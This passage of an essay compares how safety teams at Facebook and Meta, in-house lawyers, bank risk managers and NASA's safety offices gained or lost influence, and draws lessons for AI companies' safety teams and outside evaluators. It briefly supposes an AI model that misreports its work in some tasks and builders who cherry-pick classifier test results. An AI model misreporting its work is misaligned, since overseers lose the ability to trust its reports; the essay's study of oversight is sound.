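Some approved changes also did less than their designers expected. An October 2019 report, described by Bloomberg News, found that even a 90% demotion made little difference to some harmful posts, because other parts of the system had amplified them hundreds of times. If a post starts with 300 times the normal score, a 90% demotion leaves it with 30 times, and returning it to normal would take a demotion of about 99.7%. Nieman Lab (2021) adds that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so halving their scores left them at the top of the feed.

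The note on de-amplification identified a related incentive problem. Facebook apparently still judged experiments by total engagement, including the downstream engagement that the safety change was meant to discount. For example, the change might suppress a kind of clickbait that used to attract many comments. If an engineer on another team then gives extra weight to a feature that such posts tend to share, comments recover and the experiment looks successful, but the clickbait returns. The engineer may not realize that this undid a colleague's work.

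The same thing could happen at an AI company. A safety team might make an assistant ask before it sends money, while a product team earns bonuses for reducing interruptions. Getting the safety change approved once won't be enough unless the company also stops counting it as an improvement when someone removes the question.

### Changes that shipped

Horwitz and Seetharaman describe several partial victories. Facebook began promoting news stories that appealed to a broad range of users, and it penalised publishers that repeatedly shared false news or sent people to pages full of advertisements. Rosen explains that Facebook reduced the distribution of repeat offenders' posts, stopped recommending their pages, and barred them from making money on the platform.

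The penalties for false news probably passed more easily because independent fact-checkers decided what was false, so Kaplan's department couldn't object that Facebook's engineers were imposing their politics. It probably also helped that a publisher had to be caught several times before it suffered much.

But the policy staff still had some influence over who was penalised. According to the departing employee's memo, the policy staff asked colleagues to reconsider many repeat-offender decisions in early 2020, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers, and many of those decisions were reversed. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end the fact-checking programme in the United States, as Platformer reports in *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Getting a safety rule approved therefore doesn't determine who can grant exceptions or how long the rule will last.

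A change called "P(Bad for the World)" shows most clearly what executives would accept. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) explain in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook surveyed users about whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to predict which posts they would call bad. Demoting those posts made objectionable content less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this second version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had but did not affect how often people visited.

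### Losing a sponsor and a team

In September 2018, managers told News Feed staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". Cox left several months later after disagreements about encrypted messaging. He had lost most of his fights over integrity and Common Ground, according to people involved. His departure still left the remaining staff without a senior advocate, and Common Ground disbanded.

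Cox's record suggests that a sponsor can get a proposal heard and still fail to get it approved. He had returned as chief product officer by November 2020, and the next month Facebook broke up Civic Integrity, the team that worked on elections and harmful political content.

The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reported that the team's roughly 300 members would join a larger organisation called Central Integrity, under Rosen. The team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, was expected to look for another role. Haugen, who had worked on the team, told Congress that the decision felt like a betrayal of people who had sacrificed a great deal to protect the election. Monika Bickert, a Facebook executive, denied in a television interview transcribed by Media Matters that the company had dissolved the team. She said it had joined a bigger team, where people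 could share methods developed for elections and for Covid, and that more people now worked on these issues.

As with OpenAI's Preparedness team, both sides agreed that the work had moved into other teams but disagreed about what that meant. Bickert's argument is reasonable, since a warning label built for vaccines may also be useful for elections. But specialists who join a general team can end up working on other problems. By 2022, about 60 people at Meta focused mainly on elections, while others divided their time, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. The election team had more than 300 people in 2020, though some decline is natural between presidential elections.

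### Take a Break

Court cases in 2025 and 2026 showed similar disputes over teenagers' use of Instagram, which Meta owns. In 2021 Meta was planning Take a Break, a reminder to stop after a long session. The team behind the reminder wanted it on by default for younger teenagers, because few people look for such a feature in settings.

According to the school districts' brief, the team wasn't even allowed to test that version. Executives called it a "one-way door", meaning Meta would look bad if it introduced the protection and later removed it. Meta instead launched Take a Break as an option that users had to find and switch on. The company forecast that more than 99% of teenagers would not use it.

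The published adoption figures differ. The brief gives 0.45% for Take a Break and 0.26% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications. Documents shown to jurors in August 2026 gave 1.8% and 8.7%, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. The figures may cover different dates or groups of users. By either count, most of the people these features were meant to help never turned them on.

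George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's well-being team, testified that executives refused an automatic version of Take a Break because the "tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). He had also heard that the team existed mainly to protect Meta in future lawsuits. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, replied that the lawyers were focusing on one of many safety features and that its use had since improved significantly. Meta made Take a Break the default for teenagers when it introduced Teen Accounts in 2024.

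The trial ended early when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The proposed settlement requires Meta to cap children's daily time on its platforms, stop push notifications during weekday school hours, and limit features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). These measures are much stronger than a reminder that a teenager can dismiss. The jury therefore never decided whether the states' account was right. The school districts' brief is also one side's selection from a much larger set of documents.

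### How typical were the defeats?

Meta's executives say accounts like these leave out most of what the company did. Rosen wrote in 2020 that Facebook's research had informed "dozens of other changes", some of which reduced revenue, and that more than 35,000 people worked on safety and security. Nick Clegg, then vice president for global affairs, argued in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that journalists had cherry-picked the leaked material, and that some researchers' ideas have trade-offs worse than the problem they would fix.

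The size of the workforce doesn't show whether its proposals shipped, but Clegg is right that the public documents are a selective sample. An engineer whose proposal succeeds has little reason to leak the paperwork, and a plaintiff's lawyer has no reason to quote it. If 20 rejected proposals become public, the teams may have made 30 proposals or 300, so nobody outside the company can calculate an acceptance rate from these sources.

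### What made approval more likely

A proposal's effect on engagement seems to have mattered most in whether it succeeded. The two versions of "P(Bad for the World)" are the best evidence, because the same team proposed both and the main difference was how strongly they demoted posts. Osborne said that Facebook never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, but that can be true even if executives refuse most changes that reduce time spent.

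Political risk was another obstacle. According to people who spoke to Roose and colleagues, Facebook limited its tool for demoting "hate bait" (posts that attract hateful comments) to groups after policy staff found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this, saying that opponents could have sabotaged a page by filling it with toxic comments. Both explanations may be true. In July 2020, however, reviewers rejected changes to group recommendations and gave as their reason that affected political figures might accuse Facebook of bias.

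A scandal or emergency could overcome both obstacles. After the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the quality of news publishers, although Facebook treated the change as temporary. Facebook's groups are a clearer example. In August 2020, researchers told executives that about 70 of the 100 most active American political groups were unfit to recommend because of problems such as hate and misinformation. Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul*, reports that policy staff resisted action against prominent conservative groups and that other managers asked about growth. Facebook adopted some temporary limits before the election and began loosening them afterwards. After the Capitol riot, it restored them and required administrators of groups with a history of violations to approve more posts, as researchers had recommended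 in August.

A safety team without a veto should therefore keep its rejected proposals ready to use. It could prepare a weak, a medium and a strong version of each, and test how much harm each version prevents and how much it lowers engagement. Executives could then see what they give up by choosing the weak version, and they wouldn't have to wait months for a stronger one if they changed their minds. The team should also ask to keep emergency measures in force until someone shows that removing them is safe, since Facebook loosened its limits on groups only weeks before it needed them again.

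Waiting for a scandal is a poor strategy for AI risks where the harm can't be undone, such as a model helping someone release a dangerous pathogen. For these risks, a safety team needs the company to agree before launch on how much lost revenue or delay it will accept.

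## Advising and policing in one job: lawyers, compliance officers and risk managers

Like Facebook's integrity staff, a company's own lawyers rarely have the last word on what it does. But executives usually want lawyers in the meeting because they need someone to write the contracts for a deal. The lawyer who drafts a contract may also have to explain that the deal is illegal. Compliance officers, who make sure that a company follows the law and its own rules, have a similar double job, and so do risk managers at banks.

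### Partner and guardian

Ben Heineman spent nearly 20 years hiring senior lawyers as general counsel, or top lawyer, of General Electric. In *Caught in the Middle*, Heineman (2007) divides the lawyer's job into two roles. As a partner, the lawyer helps business leaders reach their goals quickly, for example by negotiating deals and simplifying contracts. As a guardian, the lawyer protects the company's integrity and reputation, if necessary from those same leaders. Executives often resist this distinction because they assume their own interests are the same as the company's.

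Heineman's main claim is that good work as a partner earns a lawyer the credibility to be a guardian. A lawyer who has helped close five deals will find it easier to raise a problem with the sixth. At GE, executives liked lawyers who could get things done. Once a lawyer had that reputation and knew the products and markets well enough, executives welcomed the lawyer into discussions of the business itself. Heineman adds in *The Inside Counsel Revolution* (2016) that the general counsel should attend the main meetings on strategy, budgets and new products.

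If a proposal was clearly illegal, such as an agreement with a competitor to divide up a market, Heineman thought the lawyer should say so at once. When the law was unclear, as it often was, he offered several options that he considered lawful but that carried different degrees of legal, regulatory, ethical and reputational risk. He stated the facts he was assuming, recommended one option and defended it. This took more work than refusing, because he and his colleagues had to find another way to reach the business goal, sometimes at extra cost.

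A safety team could take the same approach to the assistant that chases unpaid invoices overnight. In the most cautious version, the assistant drafts emails at night and a person sends them at nine. In a middle version, it sends a fixed reminder by itself, but only to customers who have had one before. In the boldest, it writes and sends emails with no restrictions on their content, up to 50 a night. The team might recommend the middle version, and the product manager would then be choosing between designs instead of arguing against a refusal.

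The law set a minimum standard for Heineman, so he could leave any illegal option off the list. An AI safety team often has to set that minimum itself. If the team lists a version it considers unacceptable just to look flexible, an executive may choose that version.

### The conditions Heineman sets

Heineman thinks a general counsel needs the support of the chief executive and the board as well as good character. The chief executive has to want a general counsel who plays both roles, say so when hiring one, and support the guardian role in difficult meetings. The board should review the candidates, and a director should interview the finalist. The general counsel should also meet the directors regularly without the chief executive. Scheduling these meetings in advance helps, because a chief executive could see a special request for one as disloyal.

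GE also had lawyers working inside the business divisions they advised. Heineman had a major say in their pay, shares and promotions, so they didn't depend entirely on their division's boss. He expected them to report legal, ethical and commercial concerns to more senior lawyers. In return, the general counsel was supposed to listen and make suggestions, without taking over or going straight to the chief executive. If the chief executive had to know, the division's lawyer and business leader got a short time to raise the matter themselves.

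Heineman considered it a firing offence to repeatedly fail to report, though GE never fired anyone for it. Some lawyers did lose pay, mainly those he had inherited, whose loyalty was to the head of their division. This suggests that the choice of lawyers mattered as well as their pay.

### Coffee's objection

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *Gatekeepers* that in-house lawyers will ultimately fail as guardians. As Heineman summarises the argument, they lack independence because business leaders can pressure and punish them, and they lack a strong reputation outside the company. In theory, an audit firm with a hundred clients can risk angering one of them, because the other 99 are paying partly for its good name. An in-house lawyer who angers their only client may lose their whole income.

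Plenty of evidence supported Coffee's view. In the accounting scandals that began with the energy company Enron, executives had kept in-house lawyers out of key decisions, or the lawyers hadn't asked hard questions. At Hewlett-Packard, investigators tracing leaks from the board used pretexting (getting private information by pretending to be someone else). The general counsel came across the practice several times but didn't look closely at whether it was legal. By 2016 Heineman was making the damaging admission that many general counsel had failed as guardians "in their eagerness to be partners".

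Outsiders have similar problems, though. Heineman complains that many outside lawyers give the answer the client wants because they're afraid of losing the work. A firm may have a hundred clients, but the partner who handles the largest one can still depend on that client.

Heineman tests his own answer on three imaginary companies.

| Chief executive | Board | What the general counsel can do | What happens to the general counsel |
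|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Argue with the chief executive, knowing the board is supportive | Can play both roles |
| Bad | Good | Report to the board, which can investigate | Probably leaves, on fair terms |
| Bad | Bad | Report some illegal acts to regulators, where the rules allow it | Resigns, perhaps giving up pay that hasn't vested |

The general counsel can remain both partner and guardian only at the first company. At the second, the board may well stop the wrongdoing, but Heineman thinks it would be highly unusual for the chief executive to leave and the general counsel to stay. A general counsel who knows this has a strong reason to keep quiet. At the third, the duty to keep a client's secrets prevents a lawyer from reporting conduct that is clearly unethical but legal. Many disputes about AI safety would involve conduct of that kind, since it usually isn't illegal to release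 a model that misreports its work slightly more often than the last one did.

Heineman expects Coffee to object that his argument avoids the problem of independence by assuming good leaders. He answers that he has identified the problem, and that the debate should now be about how companies get such leaders. This advice is useful to directors, who choose the chief executive, but less useful to a lawyer who already works for a bad one. Heineman's main suggestion for lawyers is to investigate the chief executive and the board before accepting the job.

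Heineman recognizes the danger that a general counsel depends mainly on one person. But he does not discuss a company with a good chief executive and a weak board, where a safety team's influence may not outlast the chief executive who supports it.

### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

Heineman described how the job should work, whereas Nelson and Nielsen's *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* (2000) examined lawyers' accounts of how it did. The paper draws on interviews from the 1990s with 42 in-house lawyers at 22 large American companies, and with 12 managers at one of those companies. The lawyers were unusually senior, with a quarter belonging to their company's top management group and another 45% running its law department.

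The researchers sorted the lawyers into three types. About 17% were "cops", who gave only legal advice, monitored whether people were following the law, and were prepared to refuse them. About 33% were "entrepreneurs", who gave business advice and promoted the law as a way to make money, for instance by finding a legal route into a new market. The other 50% or so were "counsel", who mostly answered legal questions but also offered some business or ethical advice.

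These shares are rough. Half the lawyers were classed as counsel, partly because that was the default category, and many of them played different roles on different days. About half of the 42 worked at a single financial company, which the researchers call Alphacorp. The entrepreneurial lawyers there tended to hold the senior posts, so the split might be different elsewhere. The interviews also took place before the Enron scandal and the stricter laws that followed it.

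More than a third of the lawyers had encountered a negative view of lawyers at their company, and many feared that executives would come to see the legal department as expendable. One lawyer said that at his company "it's a no-no to say no". To avoid seeming obstructive, 18 of the 42 said they marketed their services to colleagues, and 13 of those admitted that this affected how they gave advice. They tried to make it more palatable so that people would keep asking for it.

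Lawyers can soften their tone without giving worse advice. A lawyer who says "you could do this if you change the third clause" may be giving the same opinion as one who says "you can't do this", and is more likely to get the clause changed. But both the lawyer and the manager may find it hard to tell when the opinion has softened too.

The lawyers also had a practical reason to avoid acting like cops. One explained that managers who expect a cop will go elsewhere or "operate in the dark without lawyers". Several complained of forum shopping, in which a manager takes a question to whichever lawyer is least likely to object. At Alphacorp, managers described doing this openly. One chose a "hard-line" lawyer for a difficult negotiation with another company and a gentler one for a friendly renewal. Another wanted a debt-collection subsidiary with a much more aggressive image than its parent.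 Earlier legal advice was that this wasn't possible, so he went to a lawyer known for "empowering" solutions, who found a way.

Forum shopping can make a legal department more permissive even if no lawyer's standards change. If managers take their important projects to the most accommodating lawyer, that lawyer gains experience and friends in senior positions, while the strict one gets less important work. A safety team can prevent this by assigning reviewers itself. It should also keep a record of earlier refusals, so that a second reviewer knows what the first decided.

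But a helpful lawyer could also strengthen someone else's objection. An Alphacorp executive thought the company should tell a business partner that it was negotiating with another firm. The president of his subsidiary flatly refused. The executive went to a lawyer, who included the point in a memo on a related process without presenting it as a legal opinion. The company eventually told the partner, though the lawyer had no power to require the disclosure and it may not have been legally required.

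Nearly all the lawyers could imagine going over a manager's head to stop a deal, but few could remember having done so. Half acknowledged that businesspeople usually made the final decision about whether to take a legal risk. Rank seems to have made a large difference. Ten of the 11 lawyers in top management said they made this decision themselves, compared with 35% of the others. Yet those 11 included about the same mix of cops, counsel and entrepreneurs as the whole sample. This is weak evidence, because it rests on 11 people's descriptions of their own power, but it suggests that a friendlier style doesn't by itself give a lawyer the final say.

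### The tournament of influence

*In-House Lawyers' Ethics* (Moorhead, Vaughan and Godinho, 2018) uses interviews and a large survey to study the same pressures in Britain. It describes in-house lawyers as competing in a "tournament of influence" for standing inside the company. They are constantly told to be more commercial and strategic, which is partly advice about how to gain that standing.

The idea helps explain how a lawyer can stop objecting without ever deciding to. Influence makes future objections more effective, so a lawyer always has a reason to let the current one go and save goodwill for something bigger. A lawyer who reasons this way for ten years may become very influential without ever using that influence. Heineman's account of credibility doesn't solve this problem, because he explains how a lawyer earns credibility but gives no rule for when to use it. A safety team could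 write down in advance which findings it will always object to, whatever the effect on its relationships, so that its members would have to break their own rule to stay silent.

### Two banks and their risk managers

Risk managers at banks estimate how much the bank could lose and try to keep its managers from taking foolish risks. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time* (2008), Mikes asked whether the heads of risk departments were "compliance champions" or "business partners", which is close to Heineman's distinction. New international banking rules had expanded these departments' responsibilities, but that didn't necessarily give them more influence.

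The closest study of enabling as a strategy, Hall, Mikes and Millo's *How do risk managers become influential?* (2015), began around the same time. It followed risk managers at two British banks from 2006 to 2011, before, during and after the financial crisis. Earlier accounting research had mostly explained experts' influence by their place in the organisation and their personal connections. Hall and colleagues also examined "toolmaking", their term for how the risk managers adopted, used and reworked tools such as regular reports or sets of scenarios for the bank to plan around. They concluded that toolmaking was central to how experts compete for decision-makers' attention.

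Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013), in *How experts gain influence*, compare the risk departments at two banks they call Saxon and Anglo. The departments had the same influence on paper, but in practice Saxon's did critical work throughout the organisation, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialities.

The researchers trace the difference to four skills. Saxon's risk managers kept looking for important problems that their expertise could help with. They built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, that brought their methods to other departments. They included business managers' ideas in the tools but kept control of the design, and they made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers were strong in only some of these skills. The researchers add that two of the four can be enough, depending on the company's strategy and structure.

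An earlier paper from the same line of research, summarised in CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists*, describes a risk manager at an unnamed British bank who gradually became influential over about a decade. At one point she set out her department's view of risk in 10,000 booklets sent around the bank. The bank's chief risk director also introduced scenario planning and an early warning system. Senior managers began using these tools to judge division heads' performance in quarterly reviews, so division heads could not ignore the resulting numbers as they could the booklets.

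According to this research, the tools have to serve a goal that top executives already care about, and the experts have to stay involved in interpreting them. The second condition is easy to neglect. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model misreports its work in 4% of tasks. A product manager may present this as the model being honest 96% of the time. The researcher who built the test might know that nearly all the failures came from long, unsupervised tasks, which is how customers will use the product.

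At Netflix, by contrast, Thomas wanted security tools that developers could use without consulting a specialist, but those tools had a different purpose. A login gateway protects an application whether or not anyone understands it, so needing an expert would only slow people down. A risk report affects what happens only if someone bases a decision on it. A safety team should therefore make its protections work without explanation, and send someone to the meeting to present its measurements.

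The comparison between the banks is valuable because the two departments had similar formal positions, which makes it harder to credit Saxon's success to its place on the organisation chart. But it covers only two banks, and Saxon's executives may have been more interested in risk from the start, and so readier to use whatever tools they were given. The research is also mainly about how experts win attention, and an executive can read a risk report closely every quarter and still approve the same loans. CBS News reports that the early warning system helped the bank to plan during the credit crisis, which suggests that it affected some decisions, but the report doesn't give the number of bad risks the bank avoided.

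Meidell and Kaarbøe (2017) found something similar outside banking. In *How the enterprise risk management function influences decision-making in the organization*, they studied the history of a large oil and gas company and concluded that building risk tools over time had changed its risk department's influence.

Risk managers also face a danger in getting closer to the business. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) discusses companies that place risk experts next to the people making trades. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary of the article, the chief executive and the senior risk officer are responsible for keeping these experts from becoming "deal makers" instead of "deal questioners". As with Heineman's divisional lawyers, the remedy depends on someone senior wanting the questions asked.

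### Separating compliance from the legal department

Many companies once made the general counsel responsible for compliance as well. One lawyer in Nelson and Nielsen's study, the general counsel of a bank, shows why this can be awkward. He spent about 20% of his time as the bank's chief compliance officer, which included dealing with regulators and overseeing audits, and another 30% advising senior management. When regulators thought they had found a violation, part of his advisory work was to persuade them that there wasn't one.

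A compliance officer is supposed to find violations and make sure the company corrects them, while a lawyer defending the company may prefer to say as little as possible about them. Someone who does both jobs can also end up defending a compliance programme they designed, a kind of self-review that rules for auditors restrict. Separating the jobs means executives hear both views.

US officials have sometimes insisted that a company keep compliance separate from its legal department. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle claims that it had marketed medicines illegally. Its agreement with the health department's inspector general required a chief compliance officer who reported to the chief executive and was not subordinate to the general counsel.

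Separating compliance from the legal department has drawbacks. A general counsel is often among the most senior people at a company, so a compliance officer who leaves the legal department may lose a powerful ally and hear about new deals later. Managers can also choose which office to consult. They may ask the lawyers whether a plan is legal and, once told it is, treat the compliance officer's doubts as personal preference.

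The US Justice Department doesn't prescribe either arrangement. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) guides prosecutors who are deciding how to treat a company after suspected wrongdoing. Among other things, it tells them to ask about:

- **Authority:** how compliance staff compare with other departments in rank and pay, who decides their pay and whether to dismiss them, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because they objected
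- **Resources:** whether management has refused their requests for money or staff, and whether the company spends far more on technology for finding business than on technology for finding misconduct
- **Access to the board:** whether they report directly to directors, how often they meet them, and whether senior managers are in the room

Most of these questions would work for an AI safety team with few changes. For example, the prosecutors' question about technology would become one about how much computing power the company gives to safety tests compared with training, and the question about stopped deals would become one about the last launch that reviewers opposed.

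## Staying independent while helping product teams

Some companies take compliance away from the legal department because they fear that people who help a business will stop challenging it. A safety team that builds classifiers and shared components for product teams invites the same fear. The argument behind it has four steps:

1. People who help a product team come to share its goals.
2. They end up judging work they helped to make.
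3. They depend on the product team's goodwill, since their tools achieve nothing if nobody uses them.
4. They therefore object less than they would have done from a distance.

Fewer objections can also mean fewer problems, as with the ready-made email component. The argument is about objections that someone should have made and didn't, and people tend to discover those only after a disaster.

### Testing the argument

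Safety researchers who help a product team probably come to see things the team's way, and they may not notice. In an experiment described in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore gave all participants the same information about a company for sale. Those playing the seller's auditor valued it more highly than those playing the buyer's auditor, even though they could earn money by being accurate. Two years of shared deadlines may influence a researcher's judgment more than a role in a short exercise did. But the participants, unlike a safety researcher, had no professional reputation to protect.

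Self-review affects gatekeepers as well as builders. A reviewer who approved the email assistant in March has a reason to find the May version acceptable, because refusing it might suggest that the March approval was a mistake. A builder who has spent months on a classifier usually has more at stake, but also knows better than anyone where the classifier is weak.

How much a product team's goodwill matters depends on what that team can withhold. If it stops using a component, the safety team loses some influence, but if it controls the safety team's budget, it can cut people's jobs. Keeping a distance doesn't remove this kind of dependence, because even a gatekeeper who builds nothing needs product teams to mention their plans early and answer questions honestly.

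The comparison in the last step assumes that a distant reviewer would have objected more, but someone who has never worked with a product team may not know enough to object well. Auditors and NASA have both had to deal with this problem after failures that led to long public investigations.

### Arthur Andersen and the ban on consulting

In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen had also done some of Enron's internal auditing, so its staff were checking a system that their colleagues had helped run. Early in 2001 Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, off Enron matters after he objected to Enron's accounting and the company complained about him. Enron went bankrupt that December.

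Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans auditors of public companies from selling those clients certain services, including keeping their books, designing their financial systems, valuing their assets and running their internal audits. Auditors can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, approves.

The ban deals mainly with self-review. Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit fee to lose from the same client. The act addressed that problem by making the audit committee, instead of the executives, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor.

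Researchers have since disagreed about whether the banned services did much harm. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to narrowly meet analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked at companies in financial trouble and found no significant link between fees for non-audit services and an auditor's willingness to warn that the company might fail.

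Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar ones that didn't. They found no consistent link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or for internal auditing, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had fewer corrections, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditors something useful. But corrections were more common at companies that paid more for a miscellaneous group of other services.

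These findings are correlational, since companies chose which services to buy. Based on these studies, helping a client probably doesn't ruin an auditor's judgement in general. They are weaker evidence about the rare client that matters enormously to the firm, which is the case most like a safety team reviewing its company's flagship model.

Internal auditors, who work for the company they check, follow a narrower rule. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, they must not assess an activity they were responsible for within the previous year, but advising on it doesn't automatically disqualify them. A safety team could adopt the same distinction. An engineer who ran the shared classifier shouldn't judge it, but a colleague who suggested design changes might be able to.

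### A safety office that the programme paid for

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven crew. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the accident partly to how NASA organised its safety staff.

The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so its budget determined how much checking it received, and the people doing the checking depended on it for their livelihoods. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He advised the programme on safety and also ran a safety review before each launch, so he was assessing his own work. Government auditors had warned in 1990 that NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw,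 and NASA hadn't changed the arrangement.

This is good evidence that dependence is dangerous but weaker evidence against enabling. The problem at NASA was that there were too few safety staff and they couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own, not that they had become too attached to building things for the programme. They could approve the programme's conclusions or dispute them in a meeting. In those meetings, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put it, the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability", and more distance from the programme would have made that disadvantage worse.

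The engineers who did worry about the foam were close to the work. They asked for pictures of the damaged area, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have proved it. Safety experts should have had the authority to get that evidence, and the programme should have had to show the shuttle was safe.

The investigators preferred arrangements that kept experts close to a project but paid them separately. The Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force, has its own laboratories and follows each launch from the design requirements to the analysis after the flight. Its staff know a project well without having to please the people running it. Its launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones, though some of that gap may come from differences in the rockets.

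### The independent technical authority

The investigators wanted NASA to give an independent engineering authority control of all technical requirements and of waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. By 2003 the shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, in a news report by Warwick.

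NASA first created an Engineering and Safety Center to do independent tests and analysis. In 2005 it added the technical authority, with named engineers who answered to NASA's chief engineer rather than to the programme. The following year it moved much of that authority to the engineering departments at its field centres.

The results were mixed. Discovery, the first shuttle to fly after the accident, lost a large piece of foam during launch in July 2005. Kestenbaum (2005), in *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*, reports that a panel overseeing the return to flight gave NASA mostly high marks, but that some members added an appendix complaining of "smugness substituting for knowledge".

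The next flight, in 2006, was a clearer test. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety declined to endorse the launch because they were still worried about foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, and they accepted his decision because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely.

The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since shuttles had survived many foam strikes before Columbia. But the objection reached the person who made the decision, with two senior people's names on it, whereas in 2003 engineers' worried emails never reached the managers running the mission. Independence got the objection heard, but someone else still made the final decision, as is the case at most AI companies.

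### Three lines

Banks and many other companies organise this kind of checking with the three lines model. The people who take a risk, such as a bank's lenders, are responsible for managing it. Specialists in risk or compliance advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors then check both groups and report to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors set out the model in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The revised model allows companies to combine the first two roles but keeps the auditors independent of management.

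*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests how AI companies could use this risk management model. Researchers and product developers would manage the risks of what they build, specialist teams would support and challenge them, and an internal audit team would tell the board whether the whole system worked. Schuett argues that this could expose risks that nobody is covering and help the board oversee management.

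A safety team that both builds classifiers and reviews launches covers the first two roles. The model allows this because advice and support are part of the specialists' job, but it doesn't allow the team to be the last check on its own work. A company with a large, respected safety team and no auditors may mistake the team's very good help for independent assurance.

The three-group model has not reliably prevented failures. Many banks that failed or needed rescuing in 2008 formally had all three groups. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the system had given banks a false sense of security, because it blurred responsibility and the people meant to challenge the bankers lacked the status to do so. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by hiring junior auditors who don't understand reinforcement learning.

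### Separating builders from judges

A safety team of twelve might have eight people who build tools and four who judge launches. The builders should give the judges a list of every weakness they know about, so that the judges have the builders' knowledge without their stake in the result. The judges can then spend their time looking for weaknesses that aren't on the list.

Smaller teams will struggle to follow the rule. On a team of three, everyone may have worked on the main classifier, and a one-year wait is long when the company replaces its models every few months. Such a team could apply the rule only to high-tier launches and ask an outsider to judge those.

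Separation is mostly a formality if the builders and judges both answer to the same manager, whose bonus depends on shipping the classifier. The judges need a different reporting line, or at least someone outside the product organisation who sets their pay. They also need their own budget, including computing power. If every evaluation draws on the product team's allowance, the team is funding its own safety checks, as the shuttle programme did, and will be tempted to fund fewer.

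The company has to set the test in advance as well as the pass mark. Suppose a classifier must block 95% of attacks and actually blocks 93%. On a test of 200 new attacks, it has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck. If its builders can run five such tests and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 60%. The company should therefore decide in advance how many attempts count, and keep the results of all of them.

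Written dissent takes little effort, but it is easily weakened when others condense it. During the space shuttle Columbia's flight, staff cut a 40-minute briefing on the foam strike to a three-minute item for the mission's managers. A reviewer's written dissent should go to the decision-maker unedited, along with the recommendation, and the decision-maker should have to reply in writing. The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme goes further by making its managers responsible for critically examining a proposal themselves if nobody disagrees with it.

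Rotating reviewers between product teams limits the friendships that make objecting awkward, but reviewers lose expertise when they move. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the partner leading an audit to change every five years. If an AI reviewer moves to a new product team every 18 months and takes three months to learn its work, she spends a sixth of her time learning. The Navy's reactor programme rotates key headquarters staff through field posts but keeps its director for at least eight years. That seems a sensible compromise for a safety team too, since the head is the person who most needs the standing to argue with executives.

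### Outside evaluators

Outsiders depend on the company for access, though not for promotion. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes one way to reduce the information gap, which is to let an outside evaluator's researchers see internal systems much as employees do. METR has also published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

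Sam Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of them, Transluce, a non-profit research lab that will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests.

| Subject | Terms for Transluce |
|---|---|
| Money | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
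| Staff | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Access | OpenAI decides on requests for more, and Transluce can publish what it refused |
| Report | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Unreleased models | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Disputes | Transluce can take them to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which also gets the unredacted findings |

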